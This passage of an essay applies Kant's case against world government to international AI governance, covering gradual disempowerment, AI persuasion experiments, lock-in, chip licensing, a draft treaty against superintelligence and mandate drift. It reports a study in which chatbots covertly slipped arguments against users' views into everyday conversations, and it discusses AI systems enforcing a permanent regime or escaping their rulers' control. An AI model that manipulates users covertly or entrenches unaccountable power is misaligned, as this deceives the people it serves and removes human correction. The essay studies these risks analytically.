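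As evidence, Fang cites a 2020 review by Joshua McDonnell, which linked larger municipalities to lower political participation. But participation does not always fall as the electorate grows. Far more Americans vote for president than for mayor, and about two thirds of India's more than 900 million eligible voters took part in the 2024 general election. Yet turnout is usually lower for the European Parliament than for national parliaments. Distance probably matters less than whether voters share parties, share news media, and believe that the result will make a difference. A world state would have to build all three from very little.

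Kant saw the beginnings of a worldwide public in his own time, when he wrote that people everywhere feel a violation of right committed in one place (8:360). Fang replies that such a public may help prevent wars between members of a league but is much too weak to restrain a supreme power. That describes the present fairly, but it does not show that a stronger global public could never develop.

### Somewhere else to go

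In *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, the legal scholar Ilya Somin (2017) argues on cosmopolitan rather than nationalist grounds. The Cato Institute's summary of the essay stresses that people could not "vote with their feet" against a world government's policies by moving to another country. Kant also held that subjects have a right to emigrate, because a state does not own them (6:338).

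Leaving a country can protect the people who leave and, if the ruler fears losing more of them, the people who stay. History supports the first effect better than the second. When Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in France in 1685, well over 100,000 Protestants fled, and the ruler of Brandenburg-Prussia invited them to settle there. They were safe, but Louis kept the ban. East Germany lost about three million people to the West and responded in 1961 by building the Berlin Wall. People also can't leave unless another country will let them in.

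In a world republic, people could still leave a harsh member state for a milder one, as Americans can move from one state to another, but they could not escape the common laws. The more those laws covered, the less people could escape by moving.

### When the state no longer needs its people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could weaken people's influence over their governments without any coup or revolt by machines. States have served their citizens partly because they needed them to work, pay taxes, fight and staff offices. The paper cites the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that this dependence drove states to become more inclusive. It adds that South Korea and Taiwan, while still autocracies, had to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped to make them democracies about two generations later. If AI systems do the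 work and the fighting, a government loses little by neglecting its people.

Kant's argument weakens if machines do most of the work, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a country produces 100 units a year, 60 of them by human work, and repression halves what people produce. The despot loses 30 units and may fall behind a freer neighbour. If people produce only 5 of the 100 units and machines the rest, the despot loses only 2.5, a loss few neighbours could exploit. The figure of 60 is realistic for today, since Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60 percent of American output has gone to labour for over a century.

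Rivalry would then work against freedom. In Kant's argument, a ruler who fears neighbouring states leaves people free. Kulveit and colleagues expect that states that insist on human soldiers, officials and workers will fall behind those that don't, so the same fear pushes a ruler to replace people. A world government would not face this pressure, so it could keep people in its offices and police, though nothing outside it would force it to.

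The closest precedent is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues say that such governments become more independent of their people and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. The evidence is mixed. In a 2011 article, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo examined more than a century of countries' histories and found no general tendency for oil to cause dictatorship. Norway stayed a democracy as it grew rich on oil, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needed its citizens to run and defend the state. Its example suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state loses one kind of dependence on its citizens, but it doesn't show that they would survive the loss of every kind at once.

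Paying everyone an income from taxes on AI would keep people fed, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them. This need not leave people powerless. Politicians court retired people, who do little paid work and no fighting, because they vote, but that protects them only as long as elections are secure.

### Whether AI could talk the public round

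A critical public cannot restrain a ruler who can change its mind at will. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people to rate a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a person or an AI system arguing for it, and rate it again. AI moved opinion further than every group of human persuaders, beating ordinary people by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, and elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours each, by 4.6.

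The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. Listeners could barely tell which persuaders were telling them falsehoods. But the effect fell from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) also found that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments with 19,145 people (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*).

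The people in these experiments had agreed to a conversation with a persuader. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in ordinary use by giving 3,160 Americans a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some participants' chatbots slipped in arguments against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation allowed. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point in a yes-or-no vote. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

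The hidden campaign failed partly because the chatbot had few chances to raise the subject. It did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten of its users never saw the subject come up. Even those who did encounter its arguments shifted their views by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, probably because a passing remark is less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users also rated this chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. The test covered only one issue and used a deliberately restrained instruction, so a determined company might achieve more.

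Some of these limits depend on competition. A company that manipulates its users may lose them to a competitor, and Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could detect the manipulation by comparing chatbots' answers. A world ruler who controlled every chatbot would have no competitors and could forbid the audits. Such a ruler would not need to hide the persuasion either, and could require anyone renewing a passport to talk with an openly persuasive chatbot. Nobody has tested whether people would believe a chatbot that they distrust and cannot avoid.

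People might also stop judging for themselves even if no one manipulates them. Kant complained in *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784) that many find it comfortable to let a book or a pastor think for them (8:35), and a chatbot is more convenient than either. So far few people seem to use one this way in politics. According to figures from Anthropic that Velez and colleagues cite, users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01 percent of American conversations with the company's model Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. AI could even reduce the remoteness that worries Fang. The fisherman, if he cared enough, could ask it what the draft law would do to his harbour.

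### Tyrannies that do not end

Kant expected a universal monarchy to collapse, and the worst tyrannies of the twentieth century did end or soften. Caplan asks whether this was inevitable for totalitarian governments, which try to remake how people think and live, not just rule them. Only military defeat ended Nazi rule. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their regimes were most secure while millions of people were starving. Change came from later leaders, such as Deng Xiaoping and Mikhail Gorbachev, who were unwilling to go on as before.

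Caplan's explanation is that the party elite lost faith in their own system because they could see richer and happier countries abroad. A regime can prevent this by cutting itself off, but then it stops learning from others and falls behind, until its neighbours are strong enough to remove it. A totalitarian world state would escape this dilemma because there would be no other country to envy or fall behind.

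If each new leader has a 20 percent chance of being a reformer, the chance that a regime gets through ten successions unreformed is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. If the absence of foreign examples reduced each leader's chance to 2 percent, the regime's chance of remaining unreformed would rise to 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why small changes in the odds at each succession matter so much over centuries.

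AI might remove succession. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could allow lock-in, a political order so stable that later generations cannot change it. A regime would store its goals digitally, perhaps as AI systems with those goals, and keep many copies so that it could repair any that were damaged. AI systems that never age would run the government offices, army and police. The regime could compare each system with the stored original and replace any whose goals had drifted. They think such a regime could pursue the same goals for millions of years or more if no outside power could overthrow it.

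Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument assumes that engineers can reliably give AI systems the goals they intend. If they cannot, the ruler may lose control to the machines, but that would not free the subjects. Stored goals also need interpretation. The US Supreme Court read the same constitutional promise of equal protection as permitting racial segregation in 1896 and as forbidding it in state schools in 1954. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a regime could consult a stored copy of the mind that set the goals. But a group of founders may disagree about what to store, and a ruler may not want to be bound by past opinions.

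Caplan admits that the evidence for his argument is thin. There have been few totalitarian regimes, and he counts the collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically a single observation. North Korea has survived since 1948 and has twice passed power from father to son, even though neighboring South Korea became free and far richer. The example of a freer, richer country is therefore not enough to end a tyranny. Foreign enemies can even help a tyrant by giving him an excuse for emergency powers, as a reader objected in a comment on Caplan's Econlib summary of the chapter (2005). Caplan also cites George Orwell's suggestion in *1984* that hostile regimes prop each other up. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists resistance as another typical cause of the fall of totalitarian states, and a world state could still provoke resistance.

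None of these writers thinks a world tyranny is likely. In a post on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that one will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. On the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Somin guessed that even if a world government existed, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far below 50 percent. Both think the outcome is bad enough that even a small chance matters.

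### How much several states still protect

AI might do most of the same things to the subjects of an ordinary state as to those of a world state. The government of a country of ten million could live on taxes from machines, police its people with them and store its rulers' goals in them. If it had nuclear weapons, its neighbours could not easily remove it. Separate states therefore protect freedom less than Kant assumed. He relied on rivalry to make rulers need free subjects, and if it no longer does, many separate states could become despotisms. Caplan regards a single totalitarian world state as the worst case. But he thinks totalitarianism would also be more stable than it was in the twentieth century if a few such states divided the world, as in *1984*, because none of them would offer the others' elites a better example.

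This helps advocates of a world authority, who can say that AI is weakening the restraint their opponents defend. They can add that governments afraid of falling behind will not unilaterally limit their use of AI soldiers and officials, whereas a common authority could impose the same limits on every government. They would still have to explain what would restrain the authority itself.

Even if rulers no longer need their subjects, having separate states is an advantage because some of them may turn out differently. A single surviving republic could take in refugees, publish what other governments hide and show those governments' officials another way to live. Caplan argues that even a world divided among totalitarian states would become less stable if it split into more countries, because any one of them might liberalise. The advantage is greatest when countries succeed or fail independently.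 If they all buy AI from the same few suppliers and automate their armies out of fear of one another, they may lose their freedom at about the same time.

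## What a world AI authority would control

An authority that could forbid all governments from replacing their soldiers and officials with AI would be powerful, but it would not have to be a state. Proposals for international control of AI range from a committee that writes reports to an organisation with the sole right to build advanced systems, so Kant's objection cannot apply equally to all of them.

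### A test of statehood

Six questions show how far an international body resembles a state:

1. Can it make rules that bind members who voted against them?
2. Do its own staff carry out the rules?
3. Does it settle disputes about them, with rulings that the losing side must obey?
4. Does it command force?
5. Can it raise money without asking its members?
6. Can it give orders to people and companies, or only to their governments?

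A state does all six. The European Union makes binding laws, has a powerful court and fines companies directly, but it has no army and gets most of its money from its members. For Kant, force matters most, since the power to coerce members separates a world republic from a league. It also matters whether the same body makes the rules and carries them out, because he calls such a government despotic.

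The test must also include how wide a field the body covers. An organisation with all six powers over the smallpox virus, which only two laboratories officially keep, would hardly be a world state. AI is a much wider field. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, classes it as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or money. A body that decided how anyone may use AI would therefore have some control over hospitals, armies and newspapers, whereas one that only limited the training of the most powerful new models would have no control over most areas of life.

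### What exists in December 2026

The weakest design is a shared scientific assessment, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Experts summarise the evidence, and governments decide how to use it. The UN General Assembly created such a body in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has forty members and may not prescribe policy. At the same time, the Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss the subject. Kant's league would do more than either, because its congress would arbitrate disputes.

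Under common standards, countries agree on what developers should do but rely on each government to enforce this at home. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, is a loose version of this approach. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but accept no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign.

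The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments between companies and one government. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord could supply standards for other countries to copy, but it gives no international body any power.

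Natorski finds the same pattern across international agreements on AI. Companies and campaigners take part, but governments set the agenda and make the decisions, and most of what they agree on is not legally binding. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, explain that this is hard to change because a treaty with strict rules attracts few members, and one that everybody can accept usually requires little of them.

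On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The framework could consist of common standards or include inspection, depending on the overseers' powers. The deadline is ambitious. Cihon and colleagues note that 19 countries took 8 months to agree on tariff cuts in 1947, while 125 parties took 91 months to complete the round of trade talks that began in 1986.

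### Inspecting and licensing chips

The usual model for inspection is the International Atomic Energy Agency. Countries without nuclear weapons that join the non-proliferation treaty promise not to build any, and the agency checks what they do with their nuclear material. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, report that the agency monitors over 700 facilities with the help of about 1,400 cameras. It reports violations to the UN Security Council rather than punishing them itself. A country can also leave the treaty, as North Korea did before testing a bomb in 2006.

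Inspectors would visit data centres. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a new model exchange far more data with each other than chips that run a finished one. Inspectors could measure this traffic, or require cables too slow for training. They could also rerun some of the owner's declared work and compare the results.

Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the chemical weapons treaty's inspectorate, have called for international governance of AI's risks. A body like the one Üzümcü ran would be an inspection agency, but any member could also demand an inspection of a suspected site in another member's territory, as the chemical weapons treaty allows.

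Licensing goes further, because the body can refuse permission in advance. Scher and colleagues propose a register of every large group of AI chips, which each country would update every 90 days. Anyone who wanted to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. They also mention a stronger measure, which their draft leaves out. Every new chip would contain a lock that stopped it from working unless several governments kept renewing its licence.

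Such locks would let an international body coerce a country without sending soldiers if that country's banks and power stations ran on AI, because the body could switch off the chips. The voting rule would determine who held this power. Any government with a key could threaten every country if one refusal were enough to stop a chip, while a majority rule would require a coalition.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

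Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that expects superintelligence built by today's methods to kill everyone. Their draft treaty would ban superintelligence until researchers can make it safe, which may take decades. They concede that governments do not yet have the will to sign it. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, also calls for a ban and co-wrote an earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrows from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

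The 2025 draft limits the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. It forbids training with more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations requires advance approval, and training with fewer needs no approval. A separate limit of 10²³ operations applies to further training of existing models.

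To prevent secret training, each member country would have 120 days to place every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s under monitoring. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips to a large data centre and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a small, unmonitored group of chips could therefore break the lower limit but would struggle to reach the upper one.

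Better training methods would undermine both limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 4 × 10²¹ five years later (3⁵ = 243), few enough to escape control. The draft therefore restricts research into better general training methods and better AI chips. Officials would interview researchers and keep track of where they work. Kant called the freedom to publish the people's only safeguard. He meant criticism of the government rather than chip designs, but a ban on publishing still needs careful limits to keep officials from applying it more widely.

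Two bodies would run the treaty. A technical body would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would set policy, adopt and fund the budget, and appoint the technical body's director. The two countries would have to agree on every Council decision, and either could veto anything the technical body did. In an emergency the director could change the limits alone, but the change would expire after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

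Other members would have far less say. They could suggest amendments and attend a conference every three years, but an amendment would take effect as soon as the Council agreed on it. A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but would have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chip-making machines.

The treaty would have no army. Any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could act on its own, by sabotage, by seizing chips or, as a last resort, by military attack. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review the action afterwards. All this would also apply to countries that never signed the treaty.

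The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Suppose a country outside the treaty trains a very large model to forecast the weather. Members could treat the training itself as evidence of a threat to humanity. Kant's right of defence is a response to danger, but here members would not have to show that any danger exists. Scher and colleagues have a serious reason for the presumption, since no one can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. But the presumption leaves the country almost no way to prove its innocence except to accept the treaty's rules.

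The United States and China would remain sovereign under this treaty. Each would have inspectors in the other's declared data centres, but the Council could not order a surprise inspection of a suspected secret site in either country without that country's consent. If one cheated, the other would have to rely on its own spies and, in the end, its own weapons. In Kant's terms, they would still be in a state of nature with each other, though each would know more about what the other was doing.

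Every other country would live under rules that the same two governments made, oversaw and judged. That comes close to despotism as Kant defines it. The need for both to agree would restrain them, because rivals will often disagree about whom to punish. But it would not protect smaller countries when agreeing suits both governments.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the treaty's controls over chips and researchers. They argue that the present course is far more likely to end in authoritarian rule, because one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. Two of the same researchers were more cautious in an earlier paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). They rated the risk of a harmful political order becoming permanent as medium under both a global halt and light regulation like today's, and as high under an American project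 to dominate AI. The two assessments are easier to reconcile if light regulation leads to such a project, and Barnett and Scher doubted that light regulation could last.

### The atomic monopoly proposed in 1946

The most powerful design is an organisation that does the dangerous work itself and forbids everyone else to do it. The United States proposed this for atomic energy in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs.

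The foreign ministers of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had agreed in December 1945 to set up a UN commission on the subject. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviet side insisted that the commission answer to the Security Council on matters of security. The Soviet Union had a veto there, while most members of the General Assembly were closer to the United States.

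Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led a committee to prepare the American position, and David Lilienthal chaired its five consultants, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. In it, the consultants say that they first looked for a way to make inspection work, but gave up on inspection alone. Making fuel for power stations and making explosives for bombs require much the same steps, so inspectors would have to guess what a government intended. One type of uranium plant would need about 300 inspectors. Able scientists would not want such dreary work, and nobody can look for a factory that runs on a principle they have never heard of. Above all, countries that ran dangerous plants in competition would keep suspecting each other.

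The consultants wanted an Atomic Development Authority to control the world's uranium, run the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still use radioactive tracers, small research reactors and power stations whose fuel was hard to turn into bombs. This division would make cheating easier to spot. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be a warning sign, and inspectors would not have to work out what its ore was for.

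The Authority would have had almost no force of its own. The consultants allowed it at most a token UN guard, since no guard could hold a plant against the country around it. They relied instead on spreading plants and stockpiles among many countries. A government that seized the plants on its territory would gain no advantage over others with similar plants, and would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war. The monopoly would thus have depended on a balance between separate peoples, which is the basis for peace that Kant preferred.

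President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal to the UN, and Baruch added punishments. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and said no veto should protect them. He suggested that the UN could also punish individuals, on the principles of the Nuremberg trials. National atomic agencies would be subordinate to the Authority as far as its work required. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones.

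Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, a ban on atomic weapons first and controls afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto. The American plan would have left the United States with the only bombs during the transition, while the Soviet plan would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check on the Soviet Union.

The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses Stalin's papers to show that Moscow made a small concession. In November Stalin approved a call for permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council system, where the veto would still apply. Baruch did not compromise on the veto, and Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands were displeased with American inflexibility. Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* that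 the commission adopted his proposals on 30 December by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The proposals then had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block them, and they had effectively failed by early 1947.

The dispute over the veto was the most visible obstacle, but the plan would probably have failed without it. In August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb, and the United States wanted to keep its own bombs as a counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up the Soviet bomb, and he thought Stalin had understood that Truman would not give up the American ones.

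A similar monopoly over AI would be a single international project, perhaps modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN, with a ban on rival projects. The consultants of 1946 could rely on uranium being the only natural material able to sustain a chain reaction. The best AI chips are also easy to trace to their source, since one Taiwanese company makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them. But better training methods reduce the number of chips a rival project needs.

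Spreading the project's data centres among countries would protect it less than spreading atomic plants would have protected the atomic Authority. A government that seized an enrichment plant would still have to make its bombs, but it could use a stolen AI model the same day. Members might also find the project much harder to control than the atomic Authority. Baruch wanted the Authority to have "the great power inherent in possession of leadership in knowledge". In an AI project, that leadership could include systems better than any government's at hacking, persuasion and weapons design, and the people in charge would not need an army to threaten the members.

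### Where Kant's objection applies

The table applies the six questions to each design. The last row describes the atomic Authority with Baruch's additions.

| Design | Makes binding rules | Carries them out | Judges disputes | Commands force | Raises its own money | Reaches individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Common standards | Only for states that accept them | No | No | No | No | Through governments |
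| Inspection | The treaty sets them | Checks compliance | Establishes facts | No | No | Through governments |
| Chip licensing | Yes, on chips | Yes | Could do | Only if it can switch chips off | Could charge fees | Yes, chip owners |
| Ban drafted by Scher and colleagues | Yes | Together with governments | Yes, through the Council | Relies on members' forces | No | Partly, through interviews and auditors |
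| Monopoly on the 1946 model | Yes, on atomic energy | Yes | Left open | Token guard | Could sell power and fuel | Yes, through licences and punishment |

Kant's objection does not apply to scientific assessment, common standards or inspection, because members keep their own laws and armed forces and can leave, as in his league. An inspectorate would also give his league the impartial account of the facts it needs when one country accuses another. An AI inspectorate joined to a congress that arbitrated disputes would come closest to what he proposed.

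Kant's objection applies to a licensing body that can switch off other countries' chips if the same officials write the rules and decide when to shut the chips off. It applies to a single AI project for the same reason, and more strongly if the project's systems could overpower its members. The treaty ban is a mixed case, because it is close to an alliance for the United States and China but close to despotism for everyone else. Giving other members a vote on amendments and sending disputes to an independent court would weaken the objection without loosening the limits on training.

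Unlike Kant's universal monarch, none of these bodies would rule over the whole of life. How much protection this limit gives depends on how much of life runs on AI. In 2026 a country that lost its largest data centres would suffer badly but could still govern itself. If AI did most of the country's work, including that of its police and courts, an authority that controlled only chips could stop its government from functioning.

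## Does a narrow mandate stay narrow?

A treaty could give an AI authority power over large training runs and nothing else, but the authority might not stay within those limits. Mandate drift is the growth of an institution's powers beyond the purpose for which states created it. The argument that drift would turn even a modest AI authority into a world state has five steps:

1. People use AI in almost everything they do.
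2. To control dangerous AI, an authority must monitor computing, research and perhaps the software people run.
3. An authority can use those powers for other purposes.
4. No outside body can correct an authority that does so.
5. A limited authority therefore becomes a world state, although nobody chose to create one.

AI's wide use does not by itself give the authority wide power, just as an inspector of power-station boilers has no say over what people do with the electricity. But even a body that only limited training would have to keep extending its reach to do the same job. If training methods keep becoming three times as efficient each year, then in three years less than one H100 chip could do the work of the 16 that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty leaves unmonitored (16/27 ≈ 0.6). The authority would then have to monitor single chips in universities and small firms, or restrict research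 into better methods, as the draft treaty does.

How much an authority must monitor depends on what it is trying to prevent. Data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 percent of the most advanced chips produced in 2022, so a cap on training could leave nearly all computers unmonitored. Preventing misuse of finished models would require far more monitoring, because someone would have to check what people run.

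The same powers could be put to other uses. Barnett and Scher count it as an advantage that the ability to halt AI would also help against terrorism and "other societal disruption", a phrase some governments would apply to a general strike.

The claim that nobody could correct the authority is the weakest part of the argument. It is true of a world state, but the member states of a new AI authority would keep their own armies, taxes and courts. Anyone making the argument must therefore explain why governments that could still stop the authority would fail to do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scholars disagree about whether the growth of global institutions leads inevitably to a world state or could reverse.

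### How mandates have grown

No treaty can list every power an organisation will need. In 1948 an armed group in Jerusalem murdered the UN mediator Folke Bernadotte, and the UN wanted to claim compensation, but its charter did not say whether it could. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that the UN has whatever powers are essential to its duties, even if the charter does not mention them. This was sensible, but the same reasoning could give an AI authority powers far beyond those listed in its treaty. To prevent secret training, it might need to put cameras in data centres, then to interview programmers, then to read their messages.

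Some treaties allow an organisation's powers to grow. Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019), in *A Theory of International Organization*, point to Article 352 of the European Union's treaty, which lets the member governments add missing powers if they all agree and the European Parliament consents. Other organisations have grown without such a clause. Sinclair studied three of them, including the International Labour Organization, and argues that they expanded their powers over time without formally amending their founding treaties.

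Courts can also give a treaty more force than governments expected. The Treaty of Rome, which created the European Economic Community in 1957, did not say that private parties could rely on it in national courts or that it overrode national laws. Van Gend en Loos, a Dutch haulage company, relied on the treaty to challenge a higher duty on a chemical it had imported from Germany. Three of the six member governments argued that the company had no right to do so, but in 1963 the European Court of Justice held that it did. A year later the court declared that Community law takes precedence over national law, in the case of Flaminio Costa, an Italian lawyer who had refused to pay an electricity bill in protest against nationalisation.

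Governments could have reversed both rulings by amending the treaty, but only if they all agreed. Unanimity is supposed to protect members against new powers, but once a court has found a new power in the existing text, a single government that favors it can block its removal. Some national courts have still resisted. In 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court declared that a European ruling on bond purchases was not binding in Germany.

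An emergency can widen an institution's mandate faster than courts can. On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the UN Security Council ordered every country to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' money. Until then the Council had mostly imposed duties in response to a particular conflict. The new rules concerned no particular country and had no end date, so the fifteen governments on the Council had in effect legislated for all 189 UN members. The resolution did not define terrorism, which let some governments use their new laws against peaceful opponents. In 2004 the Council made similar general rules to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists.

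An organisation's staff may have aims of their own. In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), the political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argue that officials gain independence from governments because they appear neutral and know things governments do not. Much of their power comes from deciding what words mean. Once "development" included basic human needs, for example, the World Bank and similar bodies could reorganise whole farming regions and help regulate family planning. The staff of an AI authority would have to decide which models count as dangerous. They might begin with models that help people make pathogens, then add models that are too persuasive, and end up judging political speech.

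But officials do not always want their organisations to grow. Barnett and Finnemore note that many officials at NATO and the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe opposed the growth of theirs. *Expert knowledge as a strategic resource*, which examines standards in bioethics, argues that officials who do want to expand can move into fields outside both their mandate and their expertise, as long as governments are not deadlocked over policy.

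An agency's mandate can also grow after it fails. Before 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors mainly checked the nuclear material that governments declared. After the Gulf War the inspectors learned that Iraq had been working on a bomb in undeclared buildings, some of them at a site they had regularly visited. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors more information, wider access and the right to take environmental samples. Each country decides whether to accept it. Iran began to apply it in 2003 and stopped in 2006.

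A majority of the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted to widen its mandate over the objections of a minority. The organisation could originally establish whether someone had used chemical weapons in Syria, but not who had used them. From 2015 a joint body with the UN identified those responsible, until Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of that body's mandate in November 2017. In June 2018 the organisation's members voted 82 to 24 to let its own staff assign blame. Russia objected that this required an amendment to the treaty. In 2020 the investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks.

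The two inspectorates gained better means of doing much the same job. Neither expanded into another subject, so they are weak evidence that a narrow body will come to govern everything. They are more worrying as precedents for AI, because a body that governed only AI could still gain power over the hospitals, banks and armies that relied on AI.

### Organisations that stalled, shrank or died

Hooghe and colleagues followed 76 international organisations from 1950 to 2010 and counted how many of 25 policy fields each one covered. They distinguish organisations with an open-ended purpose, such as the European Union, from those with a specific task. By 2010 the open-ended organisations had added 6.2 fields on average since their founding, while the task-specific ones had added only about one. Hooghe and colleagues can explain more than half of the variation in policy scope by how open-ended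 an organisation's founding contract is and how far its members share norms.

A world AI authority with a precise treaty would probably keep its narrow mandate, because its members would have little in common and organisations of that kind rarely grow. Hooghe and colleagues make one exception, for a task-specific organisation whose problem spills over into other fields, and AI may be such a problem. They also count only formal responsibilities, so their data would not show an inspectorate gaining far more intrusive powers within its own field.

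Staff may also work outside an organisation's formal responsibilities. Liu (2026), in *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, classified 630,500 job advertisements from 234 organisations to find out what their staff do. Civil aviation and trade officials mostly stick to aviation and trade. But about 40 percent of the work at the International Atomic Energy Agency lies outside energy, in fields such as health and agriculture. For example, the agency uses nuclear techniques to develop new seeds. Developing seeds gives it no power over anyone, so a wide range of activities is not in itself a step towards a world state.

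Liu's main finding is that the member with the largest economy steers such changes. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, organisations without a role in AI shifted their hiring towards telecommunications and AI by about 24 percentage points, but only where that member had made AI governance a priority. The figure mostly reflects telecommunications, since AI alone made up less than 0.2 percent of the work in all the job advertisements. The largest member can also steer organisations away from a subject. In the year after Donald Trump won the 2016 election, development organisations in which the United States had the largest economy cut the share of new jobs devoted to climate by about 26 points.

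Strong members also complain openly, as in 2023, when a US Treasury official accused the International Monetary Fund of "mission creep" for its work on climate, although the Biden administration supported international action on climate change. If Liu is right, an AI authority's staff would drift toward what its strongest member wanted. The result would resemble one country ruling through an international office, which is closer to Kant's universal monarchy than an independent world bureaucracy would be. Companies could also capture the authority. Cihon and colleagues warn that a central body is cheaper to lobby than many separate ones, and cite undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic.

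The World Trade Organization shows how abruptly a mandate can stop growing. Cihon and colleagues observe that its rules became so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. But the United States complained that the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest court, was inventing obligations that governments had never accepted, and blocked the appointment of new judges until, in December 2019, too few were left to hear an appeal. After that, a country that lost a case could stall it by filing an appeal.

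Members can also withhold money. In 2011 the United States stopped paying UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural organisation, after UNESCO admitted Palestine. UNESCO lost more than a fifth of its budget.

Of 561 intergovernmental organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 no longer existed in 2015. A world AI authority would probably be harder to get rid of, because organisations with a global membership have survived better than regional ones. *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies only 21 cases since 1815 in which a major organisation died. Withdrawals don't reliably end an organisation either. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, which covers withdrawals from 1815 to 2014, finds that losing one member may make no difference, while losing several raises the risk of death. The departure of a region's dominant power can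 prompt reforms that strengthen the organisation.

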